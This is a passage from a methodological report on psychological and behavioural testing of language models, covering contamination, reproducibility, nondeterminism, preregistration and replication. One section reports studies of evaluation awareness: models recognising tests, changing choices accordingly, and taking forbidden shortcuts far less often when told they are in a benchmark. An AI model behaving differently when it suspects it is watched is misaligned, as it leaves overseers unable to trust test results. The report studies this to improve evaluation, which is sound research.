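A desirable profile alone isn't evidence of the bias either. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people, while its extraversion was about the same. Developers train models to be diligent and calm, so these scores could partly reflect how GPT-5 usually behaves. Researchers would need to compare more and less recognisable versions of the test to find out whether recognition raised or lowered the scores.

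### How often do current models suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A personality inventory is at least as easy to recognise as most safety tests, so researchers should assume that a leading model may notice one.

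A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its answer. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to showing whether the answer changes. For its audits of Claude models, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, which anyone interpreting a test score needs to know.

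Models may behave worse when they suspect a test, although one would expect them to behave better, as people do when watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what the model thinks the test is measuring helps explain the gap. For instance, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the test is measuring whether it can finish a difficult task. This resembles Orne's account, in which participants' behaviour depends on which hypothesis they think they have guessed. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained informative for ranking models.

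### Why randomisation doesn't help

Random assignment gives some protection when a few participants already know an experiment. Suppose a share p of them have read about it, and the treatment has an average effect of E_know on them and E_naive on everyone else. With random assignment, the experiment then estimates

p × E_know + (1 − p) × E_naive

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of participants know the experiment (p = 0.1), and that the effect is 3 points for them (E_know) and 1 point for naive participants (E_naive). The average effect is then 1.2 points, which is close to the effect on naive participants. The researcher can also ask people afterwards whether they knew the experiment and analyse those who didn't separately.

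All runs of one model version share the same training, so for a famous experiment p is effectively 1. The estimate is then 3 points, and there are no naive runs to analyse separately. Shuffling the calls doesn't help, because both conditions draw on the same knowledge. Subtracting the control result from the treatment result removes only influences that are equal in both, but knowledge of an experiment usually includes how the two conditions should differ. That knowledge could produce the famous effect in a model that otherwise wouldn't show it, or suppress the effect if the model recognises the problem as a well-known trap.

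A model can suspect a test in one run and not in another, because its suspicion may depend on how its reasoning happens to begin. But the prompt can also make suspicion more likely in one condition than in the other. If a moral dilemma looks more artificial with a large sum of money at stake than with a small one, suspicion changes along with the stakes and becomes a confound, as tone or length can.

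### Writing items the model hasn't seen

The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new items. A lower score on them could mean that the model had memorised the old ones, or simply that the new ones are harder. Giving both sets to people separates the two explanations to some extent:

(model on old − model on new) − (people on old − people on new)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and people's falls from 90% to 85%. The items' difficulty for people would explain only 5 of the model's 25 lost points. Some of the other 20 could still reflect features that are hard only for models.

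New items also have to measure the same thing as the old ones. Nine of the 25 studies that Löhn and colleagues reviewed had rephrased items or written new ones, and only one provided evidence that the changed test was still valid. In that study, answers to the rephrased and original items correlated, and the total scores didn't differ significantly. This suggests that the rephrased items kept their meaning, but two versions can also agree because the model recognises both.

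Changing the surface details of an item may not be enough, because a model can learn the plot as well as the wording. A story about a mislabelled jar of buttons has the same plot as the one about the popcorn. Publishing the items also makes them available for training later models, and a company that hosts a model may keep the prompts it receives.

Altered versions of classic tests, such as Ullman's, deal with learned plots more directly because they make the usual ending wrong. They work best when paired with the originals. A model that always predicts a false belief gets every original right but every altered version wrong, so it scores zero if a point requires both answers to be correct. People must agree on the correct answer to the altered version, which is harder to achieve with moral dilemmas than with false-belief stories. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have the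 ability but miss one changed word in a familiar text, as people sometimes do with riddles. Making the change more prominent, for example by having Sam look through the transparent plastic, helps distinguish these explanations. Items like "I worry about things" can't be altered this way because they have no correct answer.

### Making a test look less like a test

Giving each item its own context window removes the cues that come from a long list of similar questions. But the model may still recognise a single item from a famous inventory, and a rating scale is an obvious sign of a questionnaire. Some tests also need a sequence of items. And as the health questionnaires showed, answers without context aren't necessarily more accurate.

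Researchers can instead observe behaviour in tasks that resemble ordinary use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that starts from anonymised conversations between users and an older model. The new model writes the next response, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. They tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly between versions, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

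When researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it identified standard safety tests as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the time. This result should be compared with the model's answers in real conversations, since a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The question also suggests the possibility of a test, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would have suspected one unprompted.

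Few researchers outside the large companies have access to such conversations. It is also hard to keep a test realistic when a model acts through tools, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal an artificial environment, and that settings that looked realistic to one generation of models may look fake to the next. Real conversations also differ in many ways, so psychologists studying framing would have to take one conversation, change only the framing, and check that the edited version still reads naturally.

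### Comparing suspicious runs with the rest

When a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can separate the runs that mention a test from those that don't and compare the answers. A large difference suggests that the average mixes two kinds of behaviour. A small difference doesn't rule this out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk report that models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

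There may also be few runs without a mention of testing to compare against. If 96% of 500 runs mention the possibility of a test, only 20 don't. The mentions aren't randomly assigned, either. When the model happens to examine the scenario in detail, it may be more likely both to notice something artificial and to choose cautiously. Suspicion and caution would then be correlated even if suspicion had no effect on the choice.

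A better comparison changes the cue and keeps everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. One version of the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding this sentence reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. These are tentative results from a few days' work, and peralice chose this change because it had seemed the most informative in earlier experiments.

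Fable 5.1 may have changed little because its behaviour does not depend on whether it is being tested, or because it already suspected a test in nearly every run. The large change in Fable 5.2 is ambiguous too, because a sentence about measuring behaviour can also act as a hint to behave well. Trying a placebo sentence of similar length, and another saying that the benchmark measures speed, would help separate a response to being tested from a response to what the test seems to reward.

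Orne checked for demand characteristics by describing an experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asking how they would have behaved. If their guesses matched the results, demand characteristics could explain the findings. With a model, the researcher can show it both versions of the prompt in separate runs and ask what result the experimenter probably expects. If the model can't guess the expected direction, demand characteristics are a less likely explanation of the effect. If it guesses correctly, the researcher can rewrite the materials to suggest the opposite hypothesis and see whether the effect reverses.

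## Can another researcher reproduce the result?

Adding one sentence about a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%. Another researcher could check this by recounting those runs in the original transcripts, which should give exactly the same percentages. The researcher could also send the same prompts to the same model. Nearly all the new transcripts would differ, but the conclusion would hold if the share of runs with shortcuts fell by a similar amount.

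How close the second result has to be to the first depends on the number of runs. Suppose both studies had 100 runs per condition. The first study's drop was 27 percentage points, and chance alone could put the second study's drop anywhere between about 12 and 42. A drop of 20 points would agree with the original result, while a drop of 2 points would suggest that something had changed.

If another researcher gets identical transcripts, the model, prompts and software were probably the same as in the original study. The conclusion is no better supported, because any confound in the original prompts would also be present in the repeat.

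### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same text

The same prompt often produces different text on repeated runs at temperature 0, even though nothing is drawn at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

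Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model has to add up many products to calculate each token's score. To save time, the software can split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel, and then combine the results. How it splits the sum can depend on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. A company's server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model.

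A different batch size can therefore change the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, that tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that a model can respond differently to the same request because the server groups it with other people's requests, which vary. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same responses. A popular explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argues that this plays no part when current models generate text. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can also get varying responses, because standard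 software for running models groups requests too.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. After that change, all 1,000 texts were identical.

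The fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

For many psychological tests, rounding is a minor source of variation. On the item about worry, the most probable answer had a probability of 0.50 and the next 0.30, and rounding is very unlikely to close a gap that large. A near-tie is more likely somewhere in a long passage of reasoning, where rounding may change the final answer. At temperature 1, the random draws cause far more variation than rounding.

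The fix is still useful for checking a set-up. If the weights, software, hardware and prompts are meant to be the same, even one different token at temperature 0 shows that something has changed.

### When the model behind a name changes

Rounding barely changes a model's probabilities, but a company that hosts a model can change them a lot by replacing the weights or editing the system prompt. It can also add a filter or withdraw the model. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) that commercial developers have no obligation to disclose changes and can end access without notice. The same model may also behave differently on a chat website than through the API, because the website can have its own system prompt, safety filters and memory.

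In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, they found substantial shifts in performance on several benchmark tasks.

A new version of a model doesn't always change its scores. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a Big Five inventory every two weeks for about four months, and its scores remained stable across two versions. But researchers can't tell in advance whether an update will affect results on their test, so Lin treats evidence of reliability as expiring with each new version.

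An update can also remove a setting that an older protocol needs. Feuerriegel and colleagues mention that GPT-5 no longer lets users choose the temperature. A protocol that specifies temperature 0 can't run on GPT-5 as written.

Researchers who test a hosted model should request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, through the API. They can also watch for unannounced changes by running a few fixed prompts each day they collect data. If a prompt is run 200 times a day, a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of one answer would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If such a shift appears, they should analyse the data from before and after it separately. Even if no shift appears, the model may have changed in ways that affect only other prompts.

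Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that the main reproducibility problem was dependence on hosted models. One of their requirements, transparent test use, was that others should have access to the complete set-up, including the model's weights, the format of the prompts and answers, and the sampling settings. Only two studies fully met this requirement, and another 19 made a reasonable effort. Many studies published their settings or even their code but tested proprietary models that might not remain available. Of the remaining four studies, two discussed the issue without acting on it and two didn't address it.

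Löhn and colleagues judged whether other researchers would be able to repeat the studies in the long run. They didn't try to repeat them, so their figures don't show how often reproduction fails. Their standard is strict, because a careful study of a proprietary model fails it even while the model is still available.

Open weights solve the problem of withdrawal, since anyone with a copy of the file can keep running it. But the model's name still isn't enough to identify the file, because Llama models with the same version number come in different sizes, and many people run compressed copies that store each weight with fewer digits. The researcher should publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that others can confirm they have the same copy. Other researchers also need the template that turns a conversation into the text the model receives.

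An open model can't replace a hosted one when the claim is about the hosted one. A psychologist who wants to know how Claude responds to framing has to test Claude, and one day nobody outside Anthropic may be able to run that version. If that happens, outsiders will have only the saved responses to check.

### Many prompts, one published result

A script can try 50 prompts on a language model overnight, whereas every extra condition in research on people requires more participants. Lin warns against running dozens of combinations of prompt format and temperature and then reporting only the one that gave a significant result, as if it had been planned from the start.

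This kind of selection affects studies of a model differently from studies of people. Suppose that a framing effect averages zero across all reasonable wordings, but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the largest of 20 will be about 0.93 points on average. A researcher who publishes only that wording reports a misleading result, but anyone who runs the same prompt on the same model will get about the same effect.

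In a human study, a result selected because of lucky noise usually shrinks when others repeat the study. With a single language model, the selected effect is a real and stable property of one prompt, so repeating that prompt exactly can't reveal the selection. Testing new wordings can reveal it, because their average effect will be close to zero.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much results can vary with choices of this kind. The paper is about simulated human data, the "silicon samples" mentioned at the start of this report. Cummins, also first author of the letter about the Putin essays, used 85 real people's answers to two scales. One measured belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two scores correlated at 0.26 (95% interval 0.05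 to 0.45).

Cummins then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways by combining nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic information, and three ways of presenting the items (one at a time, one scale at a time, or all together). The simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, even though most of these choices would have looked reasonable in a published paper.

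Part of this range comes from differences between models, which don't affect a study of one model. But results also varied within a single model. When GPT-3.5 was given full demographic information and one item at a time, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1, and −0.18 at 1.5. Chance probably contributed to these differences, as each figure comes from only 85 simulated people. But chance can't easily explain the full range, because the combinations that used temperature 0 also ran from −0.40 to 0.78.

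In a second study, Cummins re-examined one of the best-known demonstrations of silicon samples. Argyle and colleagues had used GPT-3 to predict a survey respondent's answer to one question from their answers to others. They measured how strongly the answers to different questions were associated, and these associations correlated at 0.72 between the simulated and real data. Cummins tried 66 variations of the method with newer models and 500 of the respondents. The 53 variations that gave enough usable answers produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

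Researchers who test the model itself make many of the same choices, including the temperature, the prompt format, how to present the items and how to handle malformed answers. Each choice is a chance to select a convenient result. The sizes of Cummins's ranges don't carry over, since they depend on the personas, scales and models. Selection is also harder to detect in studies of the model itself, because researchers have no human figure like the 0.26 to compare with a result like −0.40 and see that it is wrong.

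### Preregistration when pilot runs cost nothing

To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data. This is much harder to do honestly with prompts, because nobody writes good ones without trying them out. The workflow paper suggests registering in two stages. Researchers first register how they will develop and check the test. Once the test is ready, they add the protocol for the main experiment before running it.

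The second plan should name one or a few comparisons as the main result. If there are several, the paper suggests the Holm procedure, which tests the p-values from smallest to largest against increasingly lenient thresholds and stops at the first one that fails. With three comparisons and an overall error rate of 5%, the thresholds are 0.05/3 (about 0.017), 0.05/2 (0.025) and 0.05. P-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 would all count as significant without a correction. Under Holm's procedure, only 0.01 does, because 0.03 exceeds 0.025. Researchers should label everything else exploratory and disclose the wordings they tried and abandoned.

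The plan also needs a rule for when to stop collecting runs, or the researcher could keep going until the result looks good. One option in the workflow paper is to stop when the 95% interval for the mean is no wider than ±0.2 on a five-point scale. The worry item has a standard deviation of 0.77 between runs, so it would need about 57 runs of one wording.

Preregistration does not prevent someone from secretly running the whole experiment first and registering it afterwards. This is easier with a model than with people, because a secret trial run may take only an afternoon and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a human trial costs money and uses up participants. Publishing the account's usage record would help, since the researchers would need to explain why it showed 60,000 runs if their paper reported 4,000.

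Held-out wordings offer stronger protection. The researcher could collect 60 wordings from people who don't know the hypothesis, choose 20 at random to experiment with freely, and have a colleague keep the other 40. When the prompts' general format, the settings and the scoring code are final, the researcher registers them and the colleague runs the 40 held-out wordings once. The estimate from those 40 is the main result, even if the first 20 gave a more impressive one. The same method works with test items.

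Cummins tried a similar split, but of people instead of wordings. In the first study, the simulation method that did best on one half of the participants gave a correlation of 0.169 there, close to the human value of 0.165. On the other half, it gave −0.02, while the human value was 0.357. In the second study, which had far more respondents, the best method's score only fell from 0.877 to 0.804. The small sample in the first study probably explains much of the failure. A held-out set can show that a result came from selection, but it has to be large enough to give a precise estimate.

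Some choices have no single right answer, such as whether to use one long conversation or separate ones. For these, Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that shows the result of every reasonable combination of choices in order of size, with the choices that produced each result marked underneath. A study with three temperatures, two layouts and four scoring rules would have 24 results. The researchers might report that the effect was positive in 19 of them, with a median of 0.4 points and a range from −0.3 to 0.9 (invented figures).

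The count of 19 depends on which combinations the researcher includes, so it isn't a probability that the effect is real. Adding ten trivial variants of a favourable combination would raise the count without adding evidence. A registered list of combinations makes this harder. The chart should also show how many answers were missing from each combination. In Cummins's second study, some usable results were based on as few as six respondents with complete answers.

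### What to archive

The table combines recommendations from the workflow paper and from Feuerriegel and colleagues with some further details.

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and size; for open weights, also the checksum and numerical precision |
| Access | API, website or own hardware; separate or continuing conversations; any memory |
| Time | Date and time of every call |
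| Prompts | The full text exactly as sent, including the system prompt and the order of options in each run |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit and reasoning effort; for local runs, also the software version and chip |
| Responses | Every raw response, including refusals and malformed answers |
| Code | Scripts for making the calls, scoring and analysis; for a model that grades answers, its version and prompt |
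| Earlier attempts | Wordings, settings and scoring rules that the researcher tried and dropped |

Raw responses are especially valuable because they let others test the scoring. Suppose that 440 of 500 answers to the worry item have a mean of 2.25, and the other 60 say that an AI has no worries. The score is 2.25 if the researcher leaves out those 60, but 2.10 if the researcher counts them as "strongly disagree". Someone who had only the final scores couldn't calculate the alternative.

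Saved responses also remain useful when others can't or don't rerun the model. Cummins's 66 variations didn't include GPT-3, but Cummins could still recalculate the original correlation of 0.72 from the responses that Argyle and colleagues had generated.

The workflow paper recommends depositing this material in a public repository such as Zenodo, in a standard format. If publication would let later models train on the items, the researcher can encrypt them and share the key on request.

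GUIDE-LLM, a checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, is the most relevant current standard for reporting. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 and explicitly covers studies of models themselves. A core team drew up 29 candidate items, 68 experts rated them, and 80 voted on a revised list. The 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the votes cover most of the table, including the exact version, access, settings, prompts, memory, processing of the answers, and code. Marks and Vollberg include the checklist with their study of how models rate wins and losses, and the GUIDE-LLM website links to completed examples.

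The experts wanted a short list, and some of what they left out of the required items matters a great deal for a single hosted model. Conversation transcripts, the reasons for the prompt design, and the risk that the test was in the training data are all optional items. No required item covers how many prompts or settings the researchers tried before choosing which to report. Researchers can therefore complete all 14 items and still leave readers unable to detect selective reporting, or to check the scores once the company withdraws the model. Those who use the checklist should also include the raw responses and a record of earlier attempts.

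## What counts as a replication when there is only one subject?

An archive of prompts and raw responses lets other researchers check what one model version did, but it doesn't show how that version would respond to new prompts or how another model would behave. Psychologists usually settle such questions by testing more people, yet some of their most durable results came from very few subjects. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how quickly people forget by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner's law of sensation rests largely on trials he ran on himself.

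### Each subject as a complete experiment

Smith and Little (2018) defend this way of working in *Small is beautiful*. If a researcher collects enough trials from one person to measure an effect precisely, that person is a complete experiment, and the next person is a replication. A paper that reports the same curve for three observers therefore contains one experiment and two replications. If 10 of 12 people show an effect, the researcher can call it fairly replicable and start investigating the other two.

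Smith and Little also simulated how averaging can hide differences between participants. They gave each of four artificial participants 400 response times in each of four conditions, and varied how many of the participants had a particular interaction between two factors. Testing each participant separately detected the interaction more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A conventional group analysis did about as well when all four had it, but its success rate fell to roughly 30% when even one did not.

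Small-sample designs suit language models in many ways, because a researcher can easily run many trials on each model and report each one's results separately before averaging. Smith and Little advise against small samples when the data per person are limited, when observation changes the behaviour, or when the goal is to estimate something about a population. With language models, a researcher can collect more data by starting fresh runs, which also keep earlier trials from affecting later ones, though a model may still recognise a test and behave differently. A small sample of models is still a poor basis for claims about language models in general.

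Vision scientists also have the advantage that their observers tend to be very similar. Their measurements are precise too, so two or three observers are often enough. Model researchers can't rely on such similarity, because whether one language model resembles another is an open question for each new effect.

### What reversals are for

Clinicians and teachers often run experiments on one person. In a reversal design, they record a child's behaviour for a while, introduce a reward scheme, withdraw it, and introduce it again. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* cites professional guidelines that require an effect to appear on at least three occasions. A new teacher or the end of an illness might happen to coincide with one change in behaviour, but coincidence is unlikely to explain all three.

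In studies of one person, repeatedly introducing and withdrawing a treatment (a reversal) helps rule out outside events, such as a new teacher or an illness, as the cause of a change. Such events don't affect a fixed file of weights. Switching back and forth between two prompts in fresh runs only adds more runs of each, and shuffling the calls already protects against drift in a hosted model. The main risk is that an odd feature of one prompt causes the result, so testing three wordings gives better protection than three reversals.

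Reversals could be useful within a long conversation, but a withdrawn instruction stays in the context window. Single-case researchers have the same difficulty with treatments that people can't unlearn. They can use a multiple-baseline design, which introduces the treatment at staggered times. With a model, a researcher could give the instruction at turn 5 in some runs, turn 10 in others and turn 15 in the rest. If the behaviour changes just after the instruction each time, conversation length is unlikely to be the cause.

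None of this shows that an effect extends to other subjects. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* states that a single-subject experiment has no generality until researchers repeat it with other individuals, and that group experiments often need similar replication.

### Seven kinds of replication

With a model, the researcher can change one thing at a time and see how far the result extends.

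| What is new | What a matching result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The model responds this way to these exact prompts | Whether other phrasings would give the same result |
| Wordings | The result doesn't depend on how the researcher phrased these items | Whether it holds for other items |
| Items | The result holds across the pool that the items came from | Whether it depends on the type of task |
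| A task for the same construct | The tendency appears in more than one kind of measurement | Whether any other model has it |
| A later version | The tendency survived an update | Whether the developer's methods caused it |
| Another developer's model | The tendency isn't peculiar to one developer | How common it is among models |
| The same model retrained with a different random seed | This way of training tends to produce the tendency | Whether other ways of training would |

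The first four rows concern one model. Lin thinks many causal claims should be limited to the first row, where a manipulation had its effect under one exact wording. The other rows add new subjects. Single-case researchers would call some of these rows direct replications, which repeat an experiment with similar participants, and others systematic replications, which deliberately change the participants, setting or treatment. (The study plan *A Wearable-Based Program to Optimise Stress Regulation, Resilience, and Wellbeing* uses both.) Retraining with a new seed is close to a direct replication, and testing another company's model is a systematic one.

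A failed replication also means something different in each row. If new runs of the same weights and prompts give a clearly different result, either the original report contains an error or the set-up has changed. If a later version behaves differently, the original claim about the older version may still be true.

Researchers also have to decide how similar two results must be to count as a replication. Statistical significance is a poor criterion, because with 50,000 runs a framing effect of 0.02 points can be significant and so count as replicating an original effect of 1.3 points. *A proposal for the assessment of replication of effects* (Manolov, Tanious and Fernández‐Castilla, 2022) instead bases its definition of replication in single-case experiments on expert judgement. A researcher testing a model could state beforehand that an effect below, for example, 0.5 points will count as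 a failure to replicate.

### Retraining as a new individual

A random seed is a number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it determines the model's initial weights and the order in which it processes the data. Two models trained with different seeds but the same design, training text and developer differ only by chance.

This makes retraining the closest analogue of recruiting another participant. The population is well defined (every model that this recipe could produce), and each new seed is an independent draw from it. Random assignment also becomes useful again. To test whether a kind of training makes models more cautious, a researcher can randomly assign seeds to training methods. But such models resemble one another more as inbred laboratory mice do than as people do, since people differ in both genes and upbringing.

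Retraining would also help interpret *Machine individuality*, a word-rating study that found consistent peculiarities in individual models. Those peculiarities might come from a developer's training recipe or from random variation in one training run, and researchers can't tell which when each model has been trained only once.

The best-known early collection of this kind, the MultiBERTs of 2022, contains 25 versions of BERT, an older model that analyses text and doesn't hold conversations. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that generate text. It added nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights, for a total of 50 training runs including the originals.

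Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, with two exceptions among the ten largest models, both of which had suffered sudden jumps in error during training. Answers to individual questions were much less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training κ was about 0.5. With four options that models choose equally often, pₑ is 0.25, so this corresponds to the same answer on about 62% of questions. Two seeds can therefore have nearly the same total score and still disagree on more than a third of the items. A psychologist who interprets a model's pattern of answers, and not just its total, may be describing one training run.

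Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are short and unreliable, and that the models differ less than their scores do. Repeating each test with new items on every seed would show whether the variation comes from the tests or the models.

A pattern can appear under every seed but vary in size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage of training at which small models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. Across nine retrained versions of the 160-million-weight Pythia, accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, but one version scored 14.7% and another 36.3%. Replacing the repeated name shifted all nine towards the correct answer.

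Larger models may differ less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike during training and then less alike. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, faster with increasing size, but the smaller ones never did. That is encouraging for research on today's much larger models, although similar probabilities on ordinary text don't guarantee similar answers to a moral dilemma.

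### Repeating only the last stage of training

Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually start from one set of pretrained weights and repeat only the later training. Repeating only that stage is more like sending the same person through a course again than recruiting a new person.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to follow instructions, with three seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of knowledge did, and for some biases one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher score. Averages over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the versions released by the original developers.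 Itzhak and colleagues consider this strong agreement, but it looks moderate to me. They also used a training method that needs less compute, which may account for some of the mismatch.

Two 2026 studies show how much the answer depends on the behaviour being tested. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* measured how well a model's confidence distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One training method averaged 0.627 over three seeds and another 0.777 over four, with standard deviations below 0.01. The 0.15 gap between the methods is far too large to come from variation between seeds.

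In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds all reasoned in Greek, as intended. But the share of responses that omitted the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the models. Someone who tested only one of them might have called it conscientious or careless, depending on which one they tested.

Three seeds are also too few to measure this variation. The standard deviation of the models' test scores was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. According to the paper, detecting its largest effect, a difference of 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds per training method.

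A comparison with one seed per method can therefore mislead. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, seemed to show that more training examples reduced the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5%. With three new seeds, the average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at all four training-set sizes. A psychologist who attributes a trait to a particular kind of post-training runs the same risk if only one model was trained that way.

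None of these studies retrained a leading chat model from scratch. Only the developers of Claude and GPT could retrain them, so outsiders can't tell which of the models' measured traits would reappear in another training run.

### Galton's problem

Outsiders can test models from several companies, but these aren't independent subjects either. Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented associations between marriage customs across about 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent, since some had probably copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. If ten societies got two customs from the same source, they provide only one piece of evidence that the customs are connected.

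Language models have both kinds of connection. Developers train on much of the same web text and use similar methods to turn the result into an assistant. They also train some models directly on other models' responses. Vicuna, for instance, is a version of Meta's LaMA further trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. When Vicuna and ChatGPT both reproduced a human pattern in the language experiments by Cai and colleagues, the second success was weaker evidence than it would have been from an unrelated model. Web pages now also contain a lot of chatbot text, so a developer can train on a rival's output without meaning to.

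Itzhak and colleagues tested how much shared ancestry matters by swapping the instruction data between OLMo and T5, again with three seeds, and comparing the resulting models' profiles across the 32 biases. On average, models with the same pretrained base were 11% closer to each other than models with different bases (distances of 1.18 and 1.33). Grouping the models by instruction data instead gave a difference of only 4%. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained also resembled each other more when they shared a base. Ten chatbots built on one open model are therefore more like ten measurements of one family than ten subjects, although an 11% difference leaves plenty of variation within each family.

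If the scores of any two models in a sample of ten correlate at 0.5, the design effect formula used earlier for wordings gives an effective sample size of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent models. Nobody knows the right correlation for today's commercial models. It surely differs between traits, and developers keep most of the models' training histories secret.

Anthropologists can choose societies that are far apart, or include a family tree in the analysis. Similarly, a researcher can choose one model per developer, or group models by what they share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) groups its models into those that differ only in their seed, those with small changes in the training recipe, and those with larger differences in data or design. Some models in the last group still shared their early training.

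### Six models as a random sample

Some researchers treat the models they tested as a random sample, hoping to generalise to other models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) shows the drawbacks of this approach. The study tested whether models can distinguish words they produced from words a user supplied. In each trial the model received either a pair of words or one word and a blank to fill in, and later had to report where the second word came from. Sometimes a model replaced a supplied word with another, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination.

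In one experiment, six models completed the same steps either in a single turn or over four turns. The four-turn format reduced reading hallucinations. The main analysis treated the six models as the only ones of interest. A supplementary analysis treated them as a sample from a larger population by adding a random intercept for each model, (1 | model), and the effect remained very strong (z = −10.9).

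But that term is only a random intercept, which assumes that the format has the same effect on every model, and the effect varied. Hallucinations fell in five models, but in Gemma 3 27B they rose from 0% to 14.6%. Accuracy in naming the source of supplied words was higher with the four-turn format in three models, lower in two and the same in one.

To generalise to other models, the analysis needs a random slope, (1 + format | model), and the relevant sample size is then six. A simple test that looks only at the direction of each model's effect can reach the usual 5% level only if all six models agree, because a split of five to one or more extreme would occur 22% of the time if the format were equally likely to help or harm any model. A test that also used the size of each effect could do better, but it would still have to estimate the variation between models from six values.

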